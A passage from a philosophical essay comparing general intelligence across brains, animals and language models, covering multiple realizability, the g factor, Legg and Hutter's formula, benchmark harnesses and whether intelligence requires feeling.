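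Networks and brains may still have something in common despite these criticisms, which don't affect Yamins's result with monkeys in the same way. But even with better statistics, accurate prediction wouldn't show that a network and a brain use the same process. A tide table predicts the water level in a harbour very accurately, but it doesn't work like the sea. To show that the process is the same, researchers have to intervene on both the network and the brain and check that the same changes have the same effects. The grammar experiments in the last section are a start, but they involved interventions only on networks.

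Many philosophers would say that we don't need such evidence, because thinking is computing and any computation can run on many kinds of hardware. Polger and Shapiro (2023), in *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, think this assumption explains why Putnam's argument has survived fifty years of objections. They point out that we can describe digestion as a function that takes in undigested food and outputs digested food, but nobody concludes that stomachs are computers. Likewise, a computational model of thinking may be accurate even if thinking isn't computing. They argue only that nobody should take the computational view as obvious, and don't claim to have shown that it's false.

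McGrath and Russin add that functionalists have their own reasons to study brains and networks closely. Someone working out the rules of chess by watching people play would benefit from noticing that the eight pieces in the front row are the same size and shape, since they probably all move in the same way. This would help even though people can also play chess with coconuts in the sand. Studying the hosts of intelligence can help in the same way, because nobody knows the rules of intelligence in advance, so we can't first write down exactly what it does and then check which hosts do it.

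### Cao's argument

Looking closely at brains may lead a functionalist somewhere unwelcome. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, accepts that minds depend on functional organization, and argues that Putnam's bet is much less attractive now that scientists know more about neurons. In outline, her argument is:

1. A host with a mind like ours must have the functional organization that a brain has.
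2. That organization includes much more than the all-or-nothing electrical signals that neurons send each other.
3. The more jobs a part has to do at once, the fewer materials it can be made of.
4. So it may be that, under the actual laws of nature, only something very like living tissue can do all the jobs that parts of a brain do.

Everyday objects illustrate the third step. Nearly anything heavy can serve as a doorstop, but very few materials work for a contact lens, which has to be clear, soft and wettable, and let oxygen through to the eye.

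Neurons are more like contact lenses. They change their own connections as they work, and they respond to nitric oxide, a gas that spreads through the surrounding tissue. Cells called astrocytes, once regarded mainly as support for neurons, help control startle responses in fruit flies. ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, also carries signals between them. Cao thinks that evolution has made the brain's metabolism inseparable from its processing of information. She says that although nobody believes a brain's colour affects how it works, a green brain is probably impossible, because no set of green materials could do everything a brain does.

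The argument casts doubt on a familiar thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same thing, and she goes on talking as before. Godfrey-Smith doubts that "the same thing" has a definite meaning here. If a chip responds a millisecond late, its function is slightly different, and these small differences accumulate as the surgeons replace more cells. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of objections to digital consciousness, notes another difference: a perfect silicon duplicate of a human, living in our atmosphere, would breathe out silicon dioxide, the main ingredient of sand.

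If Cao is right, a functionalist may have to agree with organicists about every machine built from present-day chips, though for a different reason. The functionalist principle would survive because it is only a conditional claim that if a host has the right organization, it has the right mind. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, notes that David Chalmers's principle about consciousness has the same form, and is compatible with the laws of nature allowing only neurons and similar cells to meet the condition. A variety of hosts, including crows, would also remain possible. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), also about consciousness, points out that even if only carbon chemistry will do, many different organisms could qualify, and conceivably artificial carbon-based systems could too.

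### A coarser description

One reply is that most of these details don't matter to intelligence. No two people have brains that match ion for ion, and each person's brain changes over the course of a day, so a description detailed enough to exclude every chip would probably exclude other people too.

Cao can answer that human brains vary within limits, and that silicon may fall outside those limits. Chalmers's reply, as Godfrey-Smith reports it, is that brains are noisy, so the same neuron could have given any of a range of responses, and a replacement only has to stay within that range. Godfrey-Smith objects that neurons keep changing as a result of their own activity, so an artificial replacement that was close enough in a single operation might drift away over time.

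I think Godfrey-Smith's reply is much stronger for experience, his main subject, than for intelligence. Taking a millisecond longer makes an experience slightly different but doesn't change a proof. An artificial copy of a mathematician might come to choose different problems and make different jokes, and still be as good at mathematics as she was. Speed matters more for dodging a ball, but even then a host only has to be quick enough, and doesn't have to match a human brain's timing exactly.

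Cao's position allows for part of this reply. Her doubts are mainly about the whole collection of states and processes in an ordinary mind. She is agnostic or even optimistic about narrow abilities under restricted conditions, and she cites network models of vision and hearing as relatively successful alternative realizations. The remaining dispute is whether general intelligence is more like a large set of such abilities or more like a whole mind.

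She also warns against a quick argument that problem-solving must be multiply realizable, as the coarse view holds, because "an answer is an answer", whether somebody speaks it or a screen displays it. This shows only that the output can take different forms. Pelczar would say that is enough, because he thinks only input-output properties matter for cognition. A mainstream functionalist needs a description that is more detailed than the answers but less detailed than the ions. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, whom Cao quotes, compares the pattern it would describe to the spiral of a tornado, which keeps its shape while the air in it constantly changes. Cao agrees that such a description would be valuable, but she and Chirimuuta may disagree about whether one that also fits other materials is likely to exist.

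Page's six computations are one of many proposed descriptions of this kind. They include adjusting energy to current demands, selecting what to attend to and telling oneself apart from one's surroundings. Page counts a computation only if it appears in lineages that couldn't have inherited it from a common ancestor. But he warns that describing a behaviour in these terms doesn't show that it consists of these computations, since other terms might describe it equally well. His test is whether each computation can fail while the others keep working. If researchers could produce the same pattern of separate failures in a crow, an octopus and a machine, that would be much better evidence of shared organization than a list of things all three can do.

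### Choosing the level

The philosophers William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale, whose argument Cao discusses, accused Putnam's followers of describing minds coarsely but brains finely. In a coarse description, they argued, human and octopus brains are as alike as human and octopus pains, and in a fine description both the brains and the pains differ. The same complaint applies to intelligence. "Solves unfamiliar problems" is a very rough description that fits both the crow and the child, but so is "has neurons that adjust their connections".

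But the level of detail should suit the purpose, so fairness doesn't require us to describe functions and mechanisms in equal detail. A watchmaker needs only a few words to say what watches do and many more to explain how a quartz watch differs from a wind-up one. Here the purpose is mainly to predict how a host will do on new kinds of task. If two hosts extend their successes to new tasks in the same way, and fail under the same changes, they share a capacity at a level that matters for that purpose, even if their physical mechanisms differ.

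By that standard, crows and humans probably share some capacities, such as following an abstract rule, though perhaps because their circuits are similar. Nobody has tested octopuses widely enough to say. Language models and humans may process grammar in some of the same ways, but the brain-prediction scores don't establish this, and they don't measure the many other abilities that a general intelligence needs. A finer description would separate the language-model agent from the other two, because the agent doesn't use nitric oxide or ATP as signals. Anyone who thinks this makes the agent less intelligent has to say which problems it will fail to solve as a result.

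## Can one scale measure every host?

To put different hosts on one scale, a researcher has to decide how much each test should count. Psychologists have a method that seems to avoid this decision by deriving the weights from the scores. They have used it on people for more than a century, and researchers have since tried it on mice, dogs and language models.

### Extracting g

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed to have little in common. To extract g from this pattern, a researcher gives many people the same tests and converts each score into a distance above or below the average for that test. She calculates the correlation between every pair of tests, then looks for the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the difference between people as possible. Tests that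 correlate strongly with the rest get large weights, and a test that correlates with none of them gets almost no weight.

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between people's scores on different tests at 0.45 to 0.50, and g's share of the variance at 40 to 50%. The weights given to the tests are also fairly stable. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites research in which separately constructed sets of tests yielded g factors that correlated above 0.95. g also predicts school achievement and job performance better than specific abilities do.

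A general factor in people's test scores does not show that they have more or less of some one thing in their heads. Suppose a reviewer scores a hundred cars for acceleration, braking, quietness and comfort. The scores will correlate, because makers of expensive cars spend more on every part. She could extract a general factor that would help a buyer who knew only about a car's brakes estimate its other scores, even though no single part makes the brakes sharp and the seats soft.

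In *Can the g Factor Play a Role in Artificial General Intelligence Research?*, Serpico and Frixione (2018) distinguish psychometric g, which summarizes a pattern in a population, from neurocognitive g, a supposed mechanism in each brain. Psychologists generally accept the pattern but disagree about the mechanism. Some have linked g to working memory, processing speed or brain size, but Serpico and Frixione say these associations are often weak or hard to replicate.

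Test scores can also correlate without a general ability behind them. Godfrey Thomson suggested in 1916 that mental tests might correlate because they draw on some of the same abilities, as badminton and handball do. Suppose there are 100 small, independent abilities, and each test uses 50 of them at random. Two tests will share about 25, so their scores will correlate at about 25/50, or 0.5. That is roughly the correlation found in humans, though nobody in this example has any general ability. In the more recent mutualist model, abilities start out independent and help one another to develop. For example, a child who reads well learns more words, which help her follow arithmetic problems.

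The g factor describes how people differ. If everyone had exactly the same abilities, there would be no g, but each person could be as clever as before.

### Mice, monkeys and birds

*The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reviews studies that look for g within other species. The most thorough are on mice. The standard set of five tasks includes finding a way through a maze, telling odours apart and learning to avoid something unpleasant. A first factor usually accounts for 30 to 40% of the variance. In one experiment with 26 mice, this factor also predicted how well they reasoned by exclusion, and in another, training the mice's working memory raised their scores on it. But in a study of 60 mice, the first factor accounted for only 19% of the variance, which the researchers didn't count as evidence for g.

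The evidence from apes is mixed. When Esther Herrmann and colleagues analysed tests of 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children, they found two factors in the chimpanzees, three in the children and no g in either. The children's result suggests that a missing g may have more to do with the tests than the species. William Hopkins and colleagues later gave 99 chimpanzees a slightly different version of the tests and found g. Bird studies often have tiny samples, such as 16 New Zealand robins in one and 11 bowerbirds in another. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024) used pigeons partly because researchers often give them tasks similar to those they give humans and other primates.

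In *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) combined 555 correlations between pairs of cognitive measures in animals and found an average of 0.185, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.087 to 0.287. They call this "relatively weak support" for general intelligence in animals.

That seems to contradict the 30 to 40% reported for mice, but simple arithmetic reconciles the two. If *k* tests have an average correlation of *r*, the first component in the simplest version of the method, principal component analysis, takes at least this share of the variance:

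(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

With five tests and Poirier's average correlation of 0.185, the first component accounts for at least 35% of the variance. Even if the five tests don't correlate at all, it accounts for at least 20%, because it is the largest of five components. So a first component of 35% sounds close to the human figure even when the correlations behind it are less than half as strong. Squaring the correlations gives a fairer comparison. In animals, one test accounts for about 3% of the variance in another, compared with 20 to 25% in people. Some of this difference may come from the difficulty of testing animals, since a mouse that is frightened or not hungry will do badly whatever its abilities.

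Burkart and colleagues themselves say that a factor needs further validation before anyone treats it as general intelligence, especially in primates. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* gives the same warning about a factor found in dogs. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) go further in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*. They argue that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait, and that we therefore learn little about how a species' mind works or evolved by finding it in that species.

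### Language models

Researchers look for a general factor in language models by treating each model as a test-taker. Ilić and Gignac used 591 models and 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and knowledge. Every pair of tests correlated positively. The average correlation was 0.73, which means that one test typically accounted for about 53% of the variance in another. A general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance overall.

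This is a much stronger factor than in people, but some of the reasons are mundane. A model can answer thousands of questions without tiring, so its scores contain less noise. When Ilić and Gignac looked only at their shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. None of the tests was spatial, and the three tests of knowledge were so similar that they correlated at 0.98 or more. Ilić and Gignac's planned statistical model also failed, and the 65.6% comes from one they revised after exploring the data.

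The number of factors also depends on the study. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis by Ryan Burnell and colleagues, who found three correlated factors: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. But *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) describes one factor that accounts for 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten common tests. The paper treats this partly as a defect of the tests, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

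Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Nineteen of them had complete results on five tests, and the first component accounted for 90% of the variance in those results. Newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, which by itself makes scores correlate in a sample that spans several years. After Krakauer removed the trend over time, the first component still accounted for 77%.

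| Population | Sample | Tests | Share of the first factor | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mice | 241 | 5 | 38% | Burkart and colleagues |
| Rhesus macaques | 30 | 6 | 48% | Burkart and colleagues |
| Border collies | 68 | 6 | 17% | Burkart and colleagues |
| New Zealand robins | 16 | 6 | 34% | Burkart and colleagues |
| Language models | 591 | 12 | 66% | Ilić and Gignac |
| Language models | 156 | 10 | 75% | *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* |
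| Language models | 19 | 5 | 90%, or 77% without the time trend | Krakauer |

These studies used different statistical methods as well as different numbers of tests, so the shares are only roughly comparable.

Krakauer thinks the general factor is breaking up as models specialize. On four tests, its share of the variance fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024 onward. But the second figure comes from only four models, and so few can produce a large first component even if their scores are random. Krakauer acknowledges that he can't confirm the change statistically.

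He also removed the general factor from the scores on five tests. The ten correlations that remained averaged −0.24, and seven were negative. Most of this follows from arithmetic. The five tests have nearly equal weights, so removing the factor is much like subtracting each model's own average, and a model that is above its average on some tests must be below it on others. With five tests, even random noise would leave an average correlation of about −0.25. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with difficult science questions, and school arithmetic with programming. These results are more interesting, but 19 models are a small sample to support even them.

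### Are these the same factor?

A general factor in mice, people and language models could have three different causes. In models, as with the cars, one cause may be money, since a developer with more of it can buy more computing power and better data, which improve many abilities at once. Models also learn from much the same text as one another and, unlike mice or children, have developers who work to raise their scores on well-known tests.

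To show that two populations share a factor, researchers would need to give both the same tests, find that each test has a similar weight in both, and check that the same kinds of change raise or lower the factor in both. The evidence falls well short of that. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* notes that the mechanisms behind g may differ even between animal species, since animals may rely more on learned associations where humans use rules. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) calls the analogy between language models and human test-takers mathematical, not cognitive.

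Even if factor analysis found the same factor in every group, it wouldn't put the groups on one scale, because it measures each host against the average of its own group. The average mouse and the average person therefore both score zero. A researcher could extract one factor from the combined scores of people and models, but the weights would then depend on how many of each she included. If the models were much better at recalling facts and the people at finding their way around a building, the largest factor might mainly separate people from machines.

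### Weights from mathematics

Legg and Hutter's formula gives every agent a score without comparing it to any population:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every environment *μ* in *E*

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *π* is the agent, described as a rule for choosing its next action in light of everything that has happened so far.
- *μ* is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
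- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer program could produce and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the agent's value in that environment, meaning the total reward it can expect there, between 0 and 1.
- *K*(*μ*) is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen computer, the reference machine.
- Υ(*π*), the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's intelligence.

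The weight 2^(−*K*) halves with each extra bit, so simple environments count most. This weighting keeps the total finite over infinitely many environments and reflects a preference for simple explanations that many scientists share. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find *K* for every environment, but a definition can be useful even if people can only estimate the quantity it defines.

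A more serious problem appears in a world with just three environments, whose complexities are 2, 4 and 8 bits.

| Environment | Complexity *K* | Weight | Agent A's value | Agent B's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Second | 4 | 1/16 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Third | 8 | 1/256 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Agent A's total is 0.9/4 + 0.2/16 + 0.1/256, or about 0.238, and Agent B's is about 0.185. So A is more intelligent, although it does badly in two of the three environments and B does well in both.

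Another reference machine might have a short built-in command for something that happens in the second environment and none for what happens in the first, which would swap the two environments' complexities. The agents would behave the same as before, but A's total would fall to about 0.107 and B's would rise to about 0.260, so B would be more intelligent by this measure.

The complexity of an environment can differ between two given reference machines by at most a fixed number of bits, because a program that translates from one machine's language into the other's has a fixed length. A difference of 100 bits hardly matters for an environment that takes a million bits to describe. But nearly all the weight in the formula is on environments with short descriptions, and a difference of 100 bits can change a weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or more than 10³⁰.

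Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that any agent that follows a computable rule can score as close to the maximum as you like, given a suitable reference machine. For example, an agent that only ever presses a red button can score almost as high as any agent can. The reference machine can be chosen so that a one-bit program produces an environment that gives a total reward of 1 to an agent that presses the red button forever, and 0 to an agent that ever does anything else, while every other program starts with twenty zeros. The red-button environment then has a weight of 1/2, and all the others together weigh less than a millionth, so the button-presser scores at least 0.5 and no agent can score more than about 0.500001.

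Excluding such a machine requires a rule for which machines are natural, and there is no agreed rule, although a defender of the formula can fairly say that nobody would choose that machine. The formula was supposed to remove the arbitrary choice of weights, but the choice of reference machine sets the weights and is also arbitrary. That choice doesn't affect the ranking when one agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in at least one, because the first agent then scores higher on every reference machine. But we can't rank the crow and the language-model agent this way, since each can do things that the other can't.

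### Software and what runs it

In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett argues that software has no behaviour, and therefore no intelligence, apart from the hardware that interprets it. The same string of bits might play chess on one machine, print nonsense on another and do nothing on a third. He thinks people who ask how intelligent a program is in itself make a mistake like Descartes's, with software in place of the soul and hardware in place of the body. He calls this mistake "computational dualism".

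Bennett objects that Legg and Hutter's scale treats the agent as a disembodied rule that interacts with the world through an interpreter. The same rule can do much better or worse with a different interpreter, so claims about its intelligence are subjective. He proposes describing the agent as part of the environment, with a particular body, and measuring how well it generalizes and adapts.

Bennett is right that a file on a disk isn't intelligent, but his argument is weaker against measuring a running program. Two computers that run the same chess program correctly make the same moves, so we can ignore which computer runs it. In the three-environment example, the choice of reference machine changed only the weights, not how either agent behaved. We could learn what an agent can do in each environment by describing its body more carefully, but somebody would still have to decide how much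 each environment matters.

### Capability and generality

*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo et al., 2021) argues that one number is not enough, because "general intelligence" combines capability and generality. An agent may be very capable at a few tasks, or it may reliably handle many kinds of easy tasks but no hard ones. The paper measures capability and generality separately for each agent, so neither figure depends on which other agents took the tests.

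They arrange tasks by difficulty, *h*, and let *ψ*(*h*) be the share of tasks of that difficulty that the agent gets right. Then

- capability is Ψ = ∫ *ψ*(*h*) d*h*, the area under the curve;
- spread is *S* = √(2 ∫ *h* *ψ*(*h*) d*h* − Ψ²), which shows how far the agent's successes are from forming one solid block at the easy end;
- generality is 1/*S*.

Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10. An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder has a capability of 5 and a spread of 0, so its generality is infinite. An agent that solves half the tasks at every level also has a capability of 5, but its spread is 5, so its generality is only 0.2. A third agent, which solves everything up to difficulty 2 and nothing harder, is as general as the first but has a capability of only 2. Legg and Hutter's formula does not separately identify agents like the third, which are general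 but not very capable.

Dhar and colleagues use the same kind of curve to argue against average scores. Two systems can have the same average even if one fails only the hardest tasks and the other fails trivial ones, and it would be unwise to expect them to perform equally well in a new job. Surprisingly, the machines were more general than the humans by this measure in a test that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues derived from a simple learning environment.

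But the measure requires ranking tasks by difficulty, and the ranking differs between hosts. Suppose there are only two kinds of task, naming animals in photographs and multiplying long numbers. If we rank them by how difficult people find them, photographs occupy the range from 0 to 5 and multiplication the range from 5 to 10. A calculator then solves only the tasks in the upper range, so its spread is about 7.1 and its generality about 0.14, the lowest possible for its capability. If we rank the tasks by the number of computing steps instead, multiplication occupies the lower range, and the same calculator is perfectly general.

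Hernández-Orallo and colleagues allow difficulty to be measured either by features of the task, such as the memory it takes, or by how often other agents fail it. Using failure rates makes the measure depend on a population again. Using task features avoids that, but the memory a task takes depends on the kind of host doing it. A low score for the crow or the language-model agent might therefore show only that we had ranked the tasks by how hard they are for another kind of host.

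### Which host took the test?

To measure a host on any scale, we must first decide where the host begins and ends. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, shows how much this can matter. Its small, game-like environments come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. The test follows Chollet's idea that intelligence shows in learning new things. People can solve all the environments.

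To take this test, a language model needs a harness, a program that describes the state of the game to the model, carries out its moves and controls how much of the earlier play it sees at each step. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation published two scores for the model. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, the material it can see as it works.

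Whether Astra nearly mastered the test or fell well short depends on what counts as the host. If the host is the model, there is a good case for the lower score, and the foundation treats the standard harness as the basis for comparing models. Otherwise a company could move up the ranking by improving the harness alone. But no harness is neutral, and a standard one may suit some models better than others, just as standard scissors suit right-handed people.

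If the host is the whole system a customer might use, 99.9% is the relevant score, because the context management helps produce it. It would be odd to take away a person's ability to keep track of what she had tried and call what remained her real intelligence. But we do distinguish a student's memory from her notes when we want to know how she will manage without them. Barack and Jaegle would attribute each score to the model together with its surroundings. Bennett's argument supports the same view, since it implies that the model has no score apart from everything that runs it.

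Both scores are correct, but they are scores of different hosts. A report that "Astra scored 99.9%" should say which host was measured, just as a report of a cyclist's speed should mention that her bicycle had a motor. Comparing the same kind of host each time matters more than which kind people choose.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organization Epoch AI publishes the best-known single scale for language models. Its Capabilities Index combines results from many tests, including tests that only some of the models have taken. Roughly, Epoch assumes that a model's score on a test is

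σ(*α*(*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty, *α* is how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones, and σ again squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch then looks for the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best fit all the known scores together. Two models that never took the same test can still get comparable values, as long as other models link the tests they did take.

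The index is good for following progress. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. A single test couldn't show this, because it stops distinguishing between models once most of them get nearly everything right. Epoch also has some reason to expect one number to summarize the models fairly well, because the studies of language models found large general factors.

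The zero and the unit of the scale are conventions, as they are for temperature in Celsius, so 167 doesn't mean 11% more intelligence than 150. The formula assumes that capability is one thing, so the index can't show that it is. If one model has a higher *C* than another, the formula predicts that it will do better on every test. If one model scored 9 and 2 on two tests and another scored 2 and 9, they would get similar values of *C*, and nobody could tell from the index that they were good at different things. The index also depends on which tests Epoch includes, and most common tests of language models involve text, code or mathematics.

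A person would fit the scale badly. When the foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best language model scored about 0.5% on environments that people could solve, although such models already answered science questions that most people couldn't. No choice of one *C* for a typical person and one *D* for each test would reproduce both results. The crow can't be placed on the index because it can't read the questions, and Epoch doesn't include physical tasks such as getting a grub out of a hole.

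## Does general intelligence require feeling or goals of one's own?

None of these scales measures whether a host feels or wants anything. Legg and Hutter's formula adds up rewards, but each reward is only a number, and an agent can collect it without enjoying it. Some people think a host with no feelings or goals of its own can't be generally intelligent, however well it scores.

Having feelings is different from having goals of one's own, though people often use words like "agency" or "a self" for both. Somebody who lies in bed listening to the rain has experiences but need not be pursuing any goal. The bacteria that Roli and colleagues describe need not feel anything to act for their own sake. In *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, Bruiger (2021) also distinguishes the two. He thinks nothing can matter to an agent that doesn't have to maintain itself, but he allows that an agent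 could value things without feeling.

### Thinking without senses

People who doubt that language models think often point out that the models have never seen or touched anything. Chalmers's *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024) examines the premise behind this objection, that a being can think only if it has at some time been able to sense. He uses the term "pure thinker" for a being that thinks but has never had senses or even sensory imagery.

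The idea has a long history. In the eleventh century, Avicenna imagined a man who comes into existence fully grown, floating in the air, with a veil over his eyes and his limbs spread so that they can't feel each other. Avicenna said that this man would still affirm his own existence. The floating man has senses that he can't use, whereas a pure thinker has none, so Chalmers needs a further argument:

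1. We can coherently imagine a pure thinker, for instance one that judges that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes.
2. What we can coherently imagine is possible, unless we have some reason to think otherwise.
3. Nothing we know about thought gives us such a reason.
4. So a pure thinker is possible, and thinking doesn't require senses.

Most of the argument concerns the third step. Scientists might discover that all human thinking depends on a hidden process that involves the senses, much as they discovered that water is H2O. A being without that process would then only "schmink", as Chalmers puts it. He replies that schminking would be on a par with thinking. Some psychologists hold that even abstract concepts are built from traces of seeing and touching. Chalmers accepts this for "red", but thinks the evidence is against it for "two". Even if all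 human concepts had a sensory basis, he says, this would tell us little about other kinds of mind.

A pure thinker could think about itself, about causes and laws, and about whether something outside it produces its thoughts. It could never fully grasp "red" or "loud", and it probably couldn't think about Barack Obama, since nothing would connect it to him. Chalmers therefore imagines a pure thinker that can also read and write. This being could think about Obama the way someone who knows him only from newspapers does, though its grasp of "red" would still be partial. Chalmers says that language models' lack of eyes and ears doesn't prevent them from being such beings, but he doesn't say that they are.

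The argument is fairly convincing about senses, but it shows less about general intelligence. Chalmers thinks that a human born without any working senses would very probably never learn to think, so even if a pure thinker is possible, it may be very hard to produce. A pure thinker also has no way to act on an environment, so on Legg and Hutter's definition it has no competence to measure, even if it proves many theorems.

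The argument also doesn't settle whether thinking requires feeling, because Chalmers assumes that pure thinkers are conscious and would experience working through a proof. He mentions a similar character, the philosopher Uriah Kriegel's Zoe, a mathematical genius who has no sensory experience, pleasure, pain or emotions but still experiences her own thinking. Zoe reasons without feeling only if "feeling" means sensation and emotion, rather than any experience at all.

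Chalmers adds in a note that pure thinkers would be possible even if all experience were sensory, as long as a being with no experience could think. Whether such a being could think is the question here. Someone might apply his argument to a being that proves theorems and experiences nothing. But people who believe that understanding *is* a kind of experience will reject the first step, because they think we imagine only the written proof and not anyone who understands it.

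### Understanding as an experience

The physicist Roger Penrose argues in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) that intelligence requires understanding, and that understanding requires awareness. The philosopher Galen Strawson gave probably the best example in favour of this view, also in 1994. Jacques, who speaks only French, and Jack, who speaks only English, listen to the news in French. They hear the same sounds, but their experiences differ because only Jacques understands the newsreader.

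Strawson is surely right that the two experiences differ. But Jacques's experience might just accompany his understanding, so the example doesn't show that his understanding consists in it. People can feel they understand something when they don't. A student may feel she has followed every step of a proof and then find she can't say why the third step follows from the second. People can also understand without any experience, since Jacques still understands French in dreamless sleep.

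A defender of Penrose could say that the sleeping Jacques understands French only because he would have the right experience if someone woke him and spoke to him. This is reasonable, but we would usually check his understanding by seeing whether he could do things such as answer a question about the news. Similarly, a teacher goes by a student's ability when it doesn't match her feeling of understanding.

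Penrose doesn't think a being without awareness could have all the abilities of a being with it. He argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that human mathematicians can see truths that no algorithm can establish. If he is right, awareness would affect competence, and functionalists would have to take it into account. But most logicians reject the argument. A common objection is that it assumes mathematicians can know that their own reasoning is consistent, which nobody has shown.

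### Feelings as guides

A more practical argument is that an agent needs feelings to know what matters, as Man and Damasio (2019) argue in *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines*. A living body has to keep its temperature, blood sugar and much else within narrow limits, and an animal senses how well it is doing through feelings such as hunger and pain. Things can therefore be good or bad for the animal itself. Most robots are made of tough materials and have no such needs. Man and Damasio propose building robots from soft materials full of sensors. These robots could be damaged and would have to keep themselves in working order. The paper suggests that such a machine might acquire something resembling feelings, which would motivate it and let it evaluate its own behaviour.

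Damasio's earlier research gives this some support. In 1997, Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues asked ten healthy people and six patients with damage to a lower part of the frontal lobes to draw cards from four decks. Two of the decks paid more per win but lost money over time. The healthy players began to avoid these decks, and to sweat slightly when about to draw from them, before they could say why the decks were bad. The patients showed no such response. Three healthy players chose well without ever working out how the decks differed, while three patients worked it out and still chose badly.

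Sixteen people is a small sample. In 2004, Tiago Maia and James McClelland asked players more detailed questions and found that those who chose well could usually already say which decks were better. Even if the original interpretation is correct, and reasoning isn't always enough for good decisions, it's not clear that *feeling* is what's missing. Sweat is not a feeling, and if the healthy players avoided the bad decks without knowing why, the bodily signal may have guided them without their feeling it.

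It helps here to distinguish valuing from feeling, as Bruiger does. An agent that plays cards needs some way to mark a deck as bad, but a falling number in its memory might be enough. Man and Damasio could reply that such a number covers only the harms its designers thought of, whereas a vulnerable body also registers harms that nobody expected. They may be right, and engineers could test the claim by building one machine with such a number and another with a vulnerable body, then putting both in unfamiliar places. If the vulnerable machine coped better, functionalists would learn something about how to produce general intelligence, but they could still doubt that the machine felt anything.

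### Seeing without knowing it

Some people with brain damage can use information they don't seem to experience. In 2008, Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues described a man known as TN, who had gone blind after two strokes destroyed the visual cortex on both sides of his brain. They asked him to walk without his stick down a corridor where they had placed boxes and other obstacles. He walked around all of them, although he wasn't aware of seeing anything.

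In 2007, Navindra Persaud and colleagues used bets to test the awareness of another patient, GY, who is blind in one half of his visual field. GY said whether a pattern had appeared on his blind side, then placed a small or large bet on his answer. He was right about 70% of the time, but he bet high on only about half of his correct answers. Somebody who knew when he was right would have won much more. However, a cautious man with a faint impression of the pattern might have placed the same bets.

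Reasoning is harder to study this way. In 2012, Asael Sklar and colleagues reported that people can do arithmetic without awareness. They showed sums such as 9 − 3 − 4 to one eye while flashing bright patterns at the other, which stops most people from noticing the sum. The participants then read a number aloud slightly faster if it was the answer. But Pieter Moors and Guido Hesselmann reanalysed the data in 2018 and found that the evidence for this effect was generally weak.

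There is good evidence that people can do simple tasks without awareness, but the evidence for demanding tasks is poor. Nobody has shown that a person can solve a long, unfamiliar problem without being aware of it. People who report no experience may still have had one that was too weak or brief to report.

But people with this condition, called blindsight, usually have to be prompted to guess what is on their blind side. A thirsty patient won't reach for a glass of water there, even if he would guess correctly, when asked, that it was there. This might suggest that people need experience to use information freely, and that a general intelligence would need it for the same reason.

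Block explained in 1995 why this doesn't follow. The patient lacks the experience of seeing the glass, which Block calls phenomenal consciousness. But he also lacks what Block calls access consciousness, because the information about the glass isn't freely available for him to reason with, talk about and act on. That alone could explain why he stays thirsty. Block imagines a "superblindsighter" who has trained himself to guess without prompting, so that he simply knows there is a glass on his left without any visual experience of it. No one has found such a patient. A general intelligence clearly needs something like access, but we can't tell from blindsight whether it also needs experience.

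### Denying consciousness without denying intelligence

The neuroscientist Anil Seth is sceptical about conscious machines but doesn't object to the idea of intelligent ones. His paper *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) treats intelligence as a matter of what a system can do, and adopts Legg and Hutter's definition. On this view, an ant that learns its way home across a desert arguably has some intelligence. A system is conscious, by contrast, if there is something it is like to be that system, and Seth thinks consciousness may be limited to living things. He considers real artificial consciousness unlikely on AI's current path, but more plausible if machines become more like brains or living things.

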